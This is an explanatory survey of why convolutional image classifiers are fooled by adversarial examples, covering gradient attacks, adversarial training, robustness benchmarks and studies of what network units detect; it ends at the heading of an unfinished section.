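# Why convolutional networks are fooled by adversarial examples, and what is known about the features they extract

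## What a convolutional network computes and what an adversarial example is

A convolutional network is a neural network that slides small learned filters over an image, layer after layer, and outputs a class label such as "cat" or "truck". These networks came to dominate computer vision after 2012, when one of them, AlexNet, won the ImageNet object recognition competition by a wide margin. They classify ordinary photographs very accurately. But someone who can compute how a network's output depends on each pixel can nearly always make a network trained in the ordinary way give the wrong label, by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

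### From pixels to a label

A grey digital image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three such grids, one each for red, green and blue. Most experiments on adversarial examples use one of a few standard collections of labelled images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes one with 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and cat, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 pixels on a side, so the network receives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and its usual classification task has 1,000 classes. Researchers typically feed these photographs in at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image. Early work also relied heavily on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each.

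The basic operation is easy to do by hand. Here is a 3 × 3 filter that detects vertical edges, next to a patch of a grey image that is dark on the left and bright on the right:

$$
\text{filter} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{patch} = \begin{pmatrix} 52 & 60 & 181 \\ 49 & 58 & 190 \\ 55 & 61 & 178 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The network multiplies each filter value by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. The middle column contributes nothing, and the other two columns add up to (181 − 52) + (190 − 49) + (178 − 55) = 393. The same sum is 0 on a patch of even grey and −393 on the mirror image of this patch, which is bright on the left.

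The network then moves the filter one pixel at a time, repeating the sum at each position until the filter has covered the whole image. The outputs form a grid called a feature map, with high values wherever the image goes from dark to bright. More generally, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents and can use for its decision. A layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps, and each filter in the next layer takes all of those maps as input. The network learns its filters during training.

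*Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018), a tutorial for radiologists, describes weight sharing as the key property of convolution. The network uses the same few weights at every position, so it can detect a pattern wherever it occurs and has far fewer weights to learn. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels over three colours, or about 35,000 weights, while its first fully connected layer, in which every input has its own weight to every output, has about 38 million. These counts follow from the layer sizes listed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013).

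A nonlinear function follows each convolution, most often the rectified linear unit, f(x) = max(0, x). It leaves the 393 unchanged and turns the −393 into 0. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of convolutions would be a single linear function of the pixels, however many layers it had.

Networks also shrink their feature maps. One way is max pooling, which usually keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block of outputs, so a block holding 393, 120, 0 and 35 becomes 393. This halves the width and height and makes the output less sensitive to small shifts, because an edge can move by a pixel within the block without changing the maximum. Another way is to use a stride of 2, which means moving the filter two pixels at a time instead of one.

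A unit in the first layer depends on a patch the size of one filter, and a unit higher up depends on more of the image. The part of the image that can influence a given unit is its receptive field. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a paper on medical image reconstruction, gives the recurrence that Araujo and colleagues derived for its width,

$$
r_{l-1} = s_l \, r_l + (k_l - s_l),
$$

where $k_l$ is the filter width of layer $l$, $s_l$ is its stride, and $r_l$ is how many positions across that layer's output feed the unit in question. Start with one unit at the top and work down. Three 3 × 3 layers with stride 1 give widths of 3, 5 and then 7, the example that *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) also uses. If the lowest of the three layers has a stride of 2, the field grows to 11.

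These widths are upper limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that a pixel's influence on a unit falls off with distance from the centre of the field, roughly as a Gaussian bell curve, so the pixels with a substantial effect fill only a fraction of the theoretical square. A unit that nominally covers the whole photograph may therefore depend mostly on one region of it. This is relevant to whether these networks use global shape (the arrangement of parts over the whole object) or only local shape (the contours and parts within a small region).

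What remains is to turn the last feature maps into a label. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that turns up in a great many experiments, is a typical case, and *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that uses it, sets out its layers. It opens with a 7 × 7 filter at stride 2 and ends with 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 values each. The network averages each map down to a single number, so that 2,048 numbers now stand for the image, and a fully connected layer forms 1,000 weighted sums of them, one score per class. The softmax function then converts the scores $z_i$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

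$$
p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}
$$

Scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for three classes become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is the class with the highest value, and researchers call that value the network's confidence.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the value that the network gives to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.42 if the first class is correct and 2.32 if the third is. For every weight, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to each pixel. The attacks described below depend on this pixel gradient, which training on ordinary images does not use.

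### Small changes and how to measure them

Divide all pixel values by 255, so that an image is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, and let $f$ be a classifier that gives $x$ its correct label $y$. An adversarial example is an image $x + \delta$ such that

$$
f(x + \delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n .
$$

The last condition only makes sure that the result is still a valid image. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed, and its meaning depends on how one measures the size of δ. Two measures are standard:

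$$
\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}
$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, taken over the whole image. (Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), also attack under a third measure, L0, which counts how many pixels change and ignores by how much.)

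A very common budget is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, which lets each colour value of each pixel change by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Some papers leave out the division and write ε = 8 for the same budget.

A budget in one norm has no fixed equivalent in the other, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by the full 8/255, the L2 length of the change is about 1.7. For an ImageNet photograph it is about 12. An L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 allows a change of a little over 2/255 to every value, or a change of half the full range to a single value.

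The definition also assumes that the correct label has not changed, which holds only while ε is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which would defeat any classifier. They use the L∞ norm to approximate how similar two images look to a person, and say that fuller measures are still needed. The approximation is imperfect because rotating a photograph by two degrees barely changes how it looks but greatly changes many pixel values.

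### The discovery in 2013

Szegedy and colleagues came across the effect while working on an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$, in the L2 norm, for which $f(x + r) = l$. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the label $l$, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change.

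"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that, for every network and sample studied, an altered image could be found that was hard to tell from the original. In the paper's best-known figure, AlexNet classifies a column of photographs correctly but labels the altered version of each one "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such examples was 0.0065. On the root-mean-square scale used in the paper's MNIST experiments, this is less than two brightness levels out of 255.

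They had expected a network that recognises a photograph to recognise nearly identical images too, since tiny changes do not normally turn one kind of object into another. This held fairly well for random changes. Accuracy on MNIST digits was still 51% after they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable to a person. Deliberately chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. So the harmful directions are rare enough that random noise seldom hits one, yet they found one for every image they tried.

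Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples come from accidental flaws in individual networks. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They then made adversarial examples for a network trained on the first half, scaled the changes up to a standard deviation of 0.1, and fed the images to a network of the same design trained on the second half. That network got 43% of them wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another is called transfer, and it suggests a cause in the data or way of learning that the two networks have in common. The evidence for convolutional networks was weaker at this stage, because the networks in the split-data test were small and fully connected, and the paper reported only what it called first qualitative experiments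 on AlexNet.

### Attacks that use the gradient

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$
x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)
$$

Here $L$ is the loss, θ the network's weights, and $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The method moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss.

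The edge filter from earlier shows why this is effective. The gradient of its output with respect to a pixel is the filter value that multiplies that pixel. Brightening the left column by 8 and darkening the right column by 8 lowers the output from 393 to 345, because each of the six changed pixels contributes 8 to the drop. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values that can be changed, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the accumulation of many small changes, in networks that behave almost linearly, is the main cause of adversarial examples.

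Their demonstration on a photograph of a panda has become the standard illustration of the subject. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one gradient-sign step, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the figures Yamashita and colleagues give with their reprint. The two pictures look the same. The budget was ε = 0.007, which in GoogLeNet's input scale corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, or one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The network gave "gibbon" a much higher score on the altered picture than it had given "panda" on the original, so the change had not moved the picture into a region where the network scores several classes about equally.

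One step is a crude attack, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

$$
x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)
$$

The step size is α, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. For the L∞ norm, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original value. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, starting from a random point within the budget. The steps add up to 14, so the attack can cross much of the allowed region and change direction on the way.

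A search of this kind is not guaranteed to find the worst image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better, but conceded that isolated worse points might exist that such attacks would not find.

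Robust accuracy is the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. It is an upper limit on the network's true robustness, because a better attack could lower it. One CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack and 45.8% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images classified correctly, does not depend on the attack.

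### Training against the attack

The same paper writes attack and defence as one problem:

$$
\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]
$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change within the budget that raises the loss most, while the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. Adversarial training implements this directly. For each batch of images, it runs projected gradient descent against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images instead of the originals. This takes much more computation than ordinary training, since a 7-step attack adds seven gradient computations to every update.

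For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem implies that an update computed at the inner maximum lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because rectified linear units and max pooling are not smooth and the attack finds the maximum only approximately. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training. A network trained this way is called robust, and one trained without it is called standard, though "robust" is relative, as the 45.8% shows.

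Standard training has no inner maximum. It lowers the loss on the training photographs and puts no direct constraint on the points around them. The trained network still works on new photographs, even though these are much further from the training photographs in pixel terms than an adversarial example is from the photograph it was made from. This raises the questions of what the network extracts from images that works so well on new photographs, and why accuracy on those photographs does not make it robust to small changes in each one.

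## Measurements of the gap between accuracy and robustness

Robust accuracy measured by running an attack is only an upper bound on the true value, since a stronger attack may fool the network on images that survived the first. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so nobody expects an efficient general method.

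Other methods give a lower limit by proving, for some images, that no change within the budget can alter the label. Occasionally the two limits are close. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up, lists a small five-layer network with a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 32.24% by proof and 32.64% under attack, so the true value lies between them. But that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For large, accurate networks, the provable limit is usually far too low to be useful. The figures below are upper limits unless otherwise noted.

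### Gradient masking

An upper limit on robustness is useful only if the attack used to measure it is strong, and for several years many attacks were weak. If a defender rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the network, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The attack fails and the measured robustness is high, but the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who searches in another way will find them. This lack of useful gradients in a network that is still vulnerable is called gradient masking.

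*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sorts defences that obfuscate gradients by design into three types. Some contain a step, such as rounding, that has no gradient or an incorrect one. Others add randomness, so a gradient computed from a single run is misleading. The rest pass the image through so many successive computations that the gradient becomes vanishingly small or extremely large.

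They had a countermeasure for each type. For the rounding step, the attacker runs the network forwards as usual but computes the gradient as if rounding had left the pixels unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough when the attack takes many steps. For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For very deep computations, the attacker rewrites the problem using other variables whose gradients behave normally.

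Athalye and colleagues then tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. Under the new attacks, four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy, one to 5%, one to 9%, and one to 55%. These figures are for the defences without the adversarial training that some of the papers added. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, consistent with its original claims.

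The same paper lists symptoms of masking: an attack that ignores gradients beats one that uses them, a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images, even though it could replace the whole picture. Any of these symptoms means that an attack has probably failed for a technical reason.

### AutoAttack

Researchers still had to choose and tune an attack for each new defence, and they often chose badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

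Two of the four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust the step size automatically. They start with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and halve it at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving. After halving, they resume from the image with the highest loss so far.

The two versions differ in the loss they try to raise. The first uses the ordinary training loss, which has a weakness. Take a network that gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, and multiply all its scores by 100. Every label stays the same, but the softmax value of the top class is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient of the loss becomes exactly zero. The second version therefore uses a ratio of score differences:

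$$
\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}
$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss equals −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 before and after the multiplication. (AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn.) The choice can greatly change the measured accuracy. One network in Croce and Hein's tests kept 79.67% accuracy against the first version and 41.16% against the second.

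The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's output scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the four attacks individually left 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% of images correctly classified. Together they left 44.04%, because they succeed on partly different images.

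Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, most of them from recent conference papers. For 48 of the networks, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the other network, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the original figure.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. To keep out defences that only make attacks harder to run, it excludes networks that have generally zero gradients, contain random components, or solve an optimisation problem for every image they classify. It also publishes a "best known" robust accuracy wherever someone has found a stronger attack.

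One entry, a network that uses the k-winners-take-all activation function, shows why that second figure is necessary. The function keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero, so a slight change to the image can alter which values are kept and make the scores jump. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) plotted the scores of such a network along a random direction. They found small plateaus separated by sudden jumps, so the gradient gives the slope on one plateau but no information about the next.

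The network's designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB found no adversarial examples for the network, but the two gradient attacks reduced its robust accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%. The Square Attack, which should have been the weakest of the four, reduced it to 20.44%, and all four together reduced it to 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues ran the Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever the Square Attack lowers the result of the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 percentage points.

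Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different network that combined the same activation function with adversarial training. At each of 100 steps, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image to smooth out the jumps. The network's robust accuracy fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have done much better, so the function had made the network less robust.

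This was one of thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, all from leading conferences. The designers of nearly all thirteen had already tested their defence against attacks tailored to it, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences. They concluded that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed by hand, which applies to AutoAttack too. Masked gradients are still a problem. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of the evaluation literature, cites work from 2025 that found them in a widely used variant of adversarial training under some settings, and in defences that clean up images with a diffusion model before classifying them.

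### Progress on CIFAR-10

The longest series of comparable results is for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Most of the networks in it are WideResNets, residual networks like ResNet-50 but with more filters in each layer. The table shows a selection from RobustBench.

| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| – | Standard | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
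| 2019 | Adversarial, with extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | Adversarial, with extra photographs and a larger network | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Adversarial, with 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Adversarial, with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The uncertainty described above does not affect the zero in the first row, because the attack found a change within the budget that fooled the standard network on every test image it had classified correctly. The other rows are upper limits. The figures for the later networks are more trustworthy than those for the early defences, because the later networks all use some form of adversarial training, which has remained effective against repeated attack.

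Most of the progress since 2018 has come from more data and larger networks, with the basic method largely unchanged. Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy. Even so, an attacker can make the best network misclassify about 20 of every 100 images that it classifies correctly when unaltered.

The last row is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). No newer entry ranks above it on the leaderboard, whose most recent entries date from 2024, but one has a higher AutoAttack score. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added an operator before each activation function of the same network, without retraining it. The operator replaces any value close to the average for its feature map with that average and leaves other values unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the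 average carry little information, but an attacker can exploit them. Accuracy under AutoAttack was then 75.28%, an apparent gain of 1.57 points.

Amini and colleagues point out that the operator is difficult to train through because it passes no gradient for values near the average. Athalye and colleagues devised their backward approximation for such cases. According to RobustBench, an attack using it lowers the network's accuracy under attack to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network without the operator. A second network with the operator fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of its unmodified original. The unmodified networks may not have faced an equally thorough attack, so the operator may not actually do harm, but there is no good evidence here that it helps.

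### The loss of clean accuracy

The leaderboard lists each robust network's accuracy on unaltered images, but not the accuracy of a standard network of the same design. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 184 of 186 robust networks. For 90 of them, it uses the published accuracy of a standard network with exactly the same architecture. For the other 94, it uses the most closely related architecture with a published figure. The remaining two networks had no match.

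| Test | Robust networks | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 points | 7.92 points (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 points | 4.04 points (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 points | 13.96 points (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 points | 8.52 points (30 networks) |

CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes and a tenth as many training images in each, and the accuracy loss is about twice as large. Bunzel also reports larger losses, of 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 29 on CIFAR-100, but these compare the robust networks with the best standard classifier of any design, so they combine the effect of robustness with that of a better architecture.

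The matched figures come from different papers with different training recipes, which alone can shift the result by more than a point. For WideResNet-28-10, Bunzel uses a published accuracy of 96.0%, but the standard network on RobustBench with the same architecture scores 94.78%. The averages also combine old networks with new ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, only a point or two below standard networks of similar design. Two of those ten combine a robust network with a standard one, which raises the average a little. More importantly, nearly all of the ten were trained on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images that the standard networks were not trained on.

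On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy has become small when enough data is available. On the harder tasks it remains clear even for the ten best networks, which average 74.87% on CIFAR-100 and 77.94% on ImageNet, against typical matched values of 80.75% and 83.12%. These measurements of existing networks do not establish that the loss is unavoidable, although there are proofs of a trade-off for simplified kinds of data.

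### How far more data and computing power can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether scale alone would close the remaining gap. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and varied the quality of the images by using different image generators. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it reduces to

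$$
L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E
$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants that the fit determines. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The fitted formula also predicted the losses on two sets of synthetic images that had played no part in the fitting.

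It implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same computing budget, a network less than a third of the size, trained on more images, reached 71.59%, compared with the previous record of 70.69%.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, however much computing power goes into training. They also put human accuracy near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their best network needed more than 10<sup>21</sup>, so the prediction extends many orders of magnitude beyond anything they trained. It also assumes that nobody finds a better training method or architecture than the ones they fitted. The prediction is good evidence that current methods will not close the gap with any realistic amount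 of computing power, but the exact level of the plateau is much less certain.

The plateau may be below 100% because some of the altered images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong after AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled all the altered images and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also labelled them. The three people then labelled the original versions.

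Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, and at least 21% lower for every one of them. An image counted as valid if two of the four judges gave it the original label, or if one judge did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the judges gave the same wrong answer, and on inspection these images do seem to show an object of the wrong class. The other invalid images show nothing clear.

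If people also correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted plateau, which Bartoldson and colleagues take as support for both figures. But all three judges belonged to the team, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images, so the match to within a point could easily be luck. There is better evidence that invalid images exist than for exactly how many there are.

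Most of the gap between the network and people remains when the 727 invalid images are removed. The network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the corresponding estimate for people is 96.46%. Nearly three quarters of all the network's errors are on images that still show the right object by the study's rule. Invalid images also explain little of the 0% robust accuracy of standard networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which changes made to fool robust networks misled people far more readily than changes made to fool standard networks, which misled people only when they had very little time to look.

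These robust accuracy figures are also limited to one kind of change. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training on L∞ changes alone gives only limited robustness under other measures. Talluri describes a later benchmark by Dai and colleagues, which tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the worst kind for each network, accuracy was below random guessing.

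### Transfer, universal changes and physical objects

In the attacks described so far, the attacker knows every weight of the network and computes a separate change for each image. Adversarial examples can work without either condition, though less reliably.

Szegedy and colleagues had already shown that adversarial examples transfer between small networks trained on different halves of the data. Among the CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard, Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between standard networks, between robust networks, and from standard networks to robust ones, but poorly from robust networks to standard ones. This asymmetry helps test explanations, because a cause that affected all networks in the same way would not produce it.

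Adversarial examples made for one network often fail on another. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, and the change to the input often has to be much larger than in a direct attack. Two networks of the same design can differ substantially internally if their training starts from different random weights. Transfer works best when the two networks are nearly identical. One defence on RobustBench adds a component to an existing robust network and scores 71.28% under AutoAttack, but its score falls to 64.20% when the attacker also tries adversarial examples made for the original network.

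In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that a single change can also work on many images. They built up a pattern by going through a sample of ImageNet photographs one by one. Whenever the pattern failed to change a photograph's label, they added the smallest extra change that did, then scaled or clipped the result to keep it within a size limit. The finished pattern was hard to see, yet it changed the labels of most new photographs and had some effect on other networks. So at least some of the directions that fool a network are common to images of quite different things.

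Physical attacks are harder because the change must still work after being printed and photographed, in different lighting and from different distances. In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered ImageNet photographs, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that a network still misclassified many of them. Two years later, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a speed limit sign from a range of distances and angles. Attackers make such changes robust by averaging the gradient over many simulated views, as Athalye and colleagues did for random defences. However, stickers are plainly visible, so these results are weak evidence about changes within a small pixel budget.

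Results from academic papers also do not carry over directly to products. At the NDSS security symposium in 2025, Wang and colleagues reported tests of published attacks against the traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but overall they succeeded much less often than the academic papers had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so an attack meant to hide the sign has to work throughout the car's approach.

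### The facts to be explained

An explanation of why convolutional networks are vulnerable has to account for the following:

1. Standard training gives about 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of zero at 8/255.
2. Random noise does far less damage than a deliberately chosen change of the same size.
3. Adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained networks, but not always, and those made for robust networks transfer poorly to standard ones.
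4. One fixed pattern can change the labels of most photographs.
5. Adversarial training makes networks substantially more robust, and adding data and network size helps further, but a large gap remains and appears to close very slowly.
6. Robust networks usually lose some clean accuracy. The loss is larger with 100 classes than with ten, and smaller for the usual L2 budget than for the usual L∞ budget.
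7. Robustness to one kind of change gives only limited protection against others.
8. When an attacker targets a robust network, some of the altered images mislead people too.

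## What the units inside a convolutional network respond to

A convolutional network computes thousands of feature maps between the pixels and the label. The most direct way to find out what the network extracts from images is to examine these maps one at a time. The same filter produces every value in a map, so researchers usually treat the whole map as one unit and call its values the unit's activations. A unit in the first layer is easy to understand because its filter applies directly to the pixels and can be viewed as a small picture. In later layers, a filter combines other feature maps, so it is harder to work out what the unit responds to.

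Much of this work uses GoogLeNet, the network that labelled the altered panda "gibbon". Researchers in this area usually call it InceptionV1.

### Finding or making images that excite a unit

The simplest way to study what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network and collect the ones that activate the unit most. If they all contain dog heads, the unit may respond to dog heads, or to fur or something else that photographs of dogs have in common. These images also show only what activates the unit most strongly, so Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, divided each activation range into ten equal intervals and drew photographs at random from every interval.

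Feature visualisation generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. It starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel, moves the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. This is much like projected gradient descent, with the unit's activation in place of the loss and no perturbation budget. The generated image has an advantage over a photograph because whatever appears in it is there because it raised the activation, whereas a photograph also contains things that merely appear alongside what activates the unit.

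Without added constraints, the method produces images full of noise and meaningless fine patterns, according to *Feature Visualization* (2017), a guide to the technique. These images activate the unit strongly and seem closely related to adversarial examples. To get recognisable pictures, researchers may penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and scale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. They can also restrict the search to images that a separate image generator can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but makes it hard to tell whether a detail came from the network or the generator.

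A single generated image can still give the wrong idea of what a unit responds to. For one unit, the method produced eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several images at once, adding a term that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur texture. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

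The constraints also exclude the noise-like patterns that strongly excited these units in the unconstrained search, and those patterns matter for adversarial examples. A clear picture of a dog's head therefore shows one thing that activates a unit, but not everything that does.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a score. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, enlarged its feature map to the size of the image, and marked the region above that level. They then compared this region $M$ with the region $L$ that carries a concept's label, summing over all images:

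$$
\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}
$$

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two 100-pixel regions pass if they share only eight pixels. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appear in the fifth. Bau and colleagues automatically labelled units with concepts from a fixed list, then asked people whether each label described most of the image patches that activated the unit. Among fifth-layer units that people could interpret, raters accepted the automatic label for 71%, compared with 91% for labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method can find only the concepts on its list, which has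 few words for simple patterns.

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random combinations of units looked just as meaningful as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer by applying a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all 256. The number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80%, so single units match human concepts far more often than random mixtures do.

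However, the rotation loses no information. If the next layer first reverses it, the network gives exactly the same labels as before. A network could therefore be just as accurate with far fewer recognisable units.

### From edges to a car

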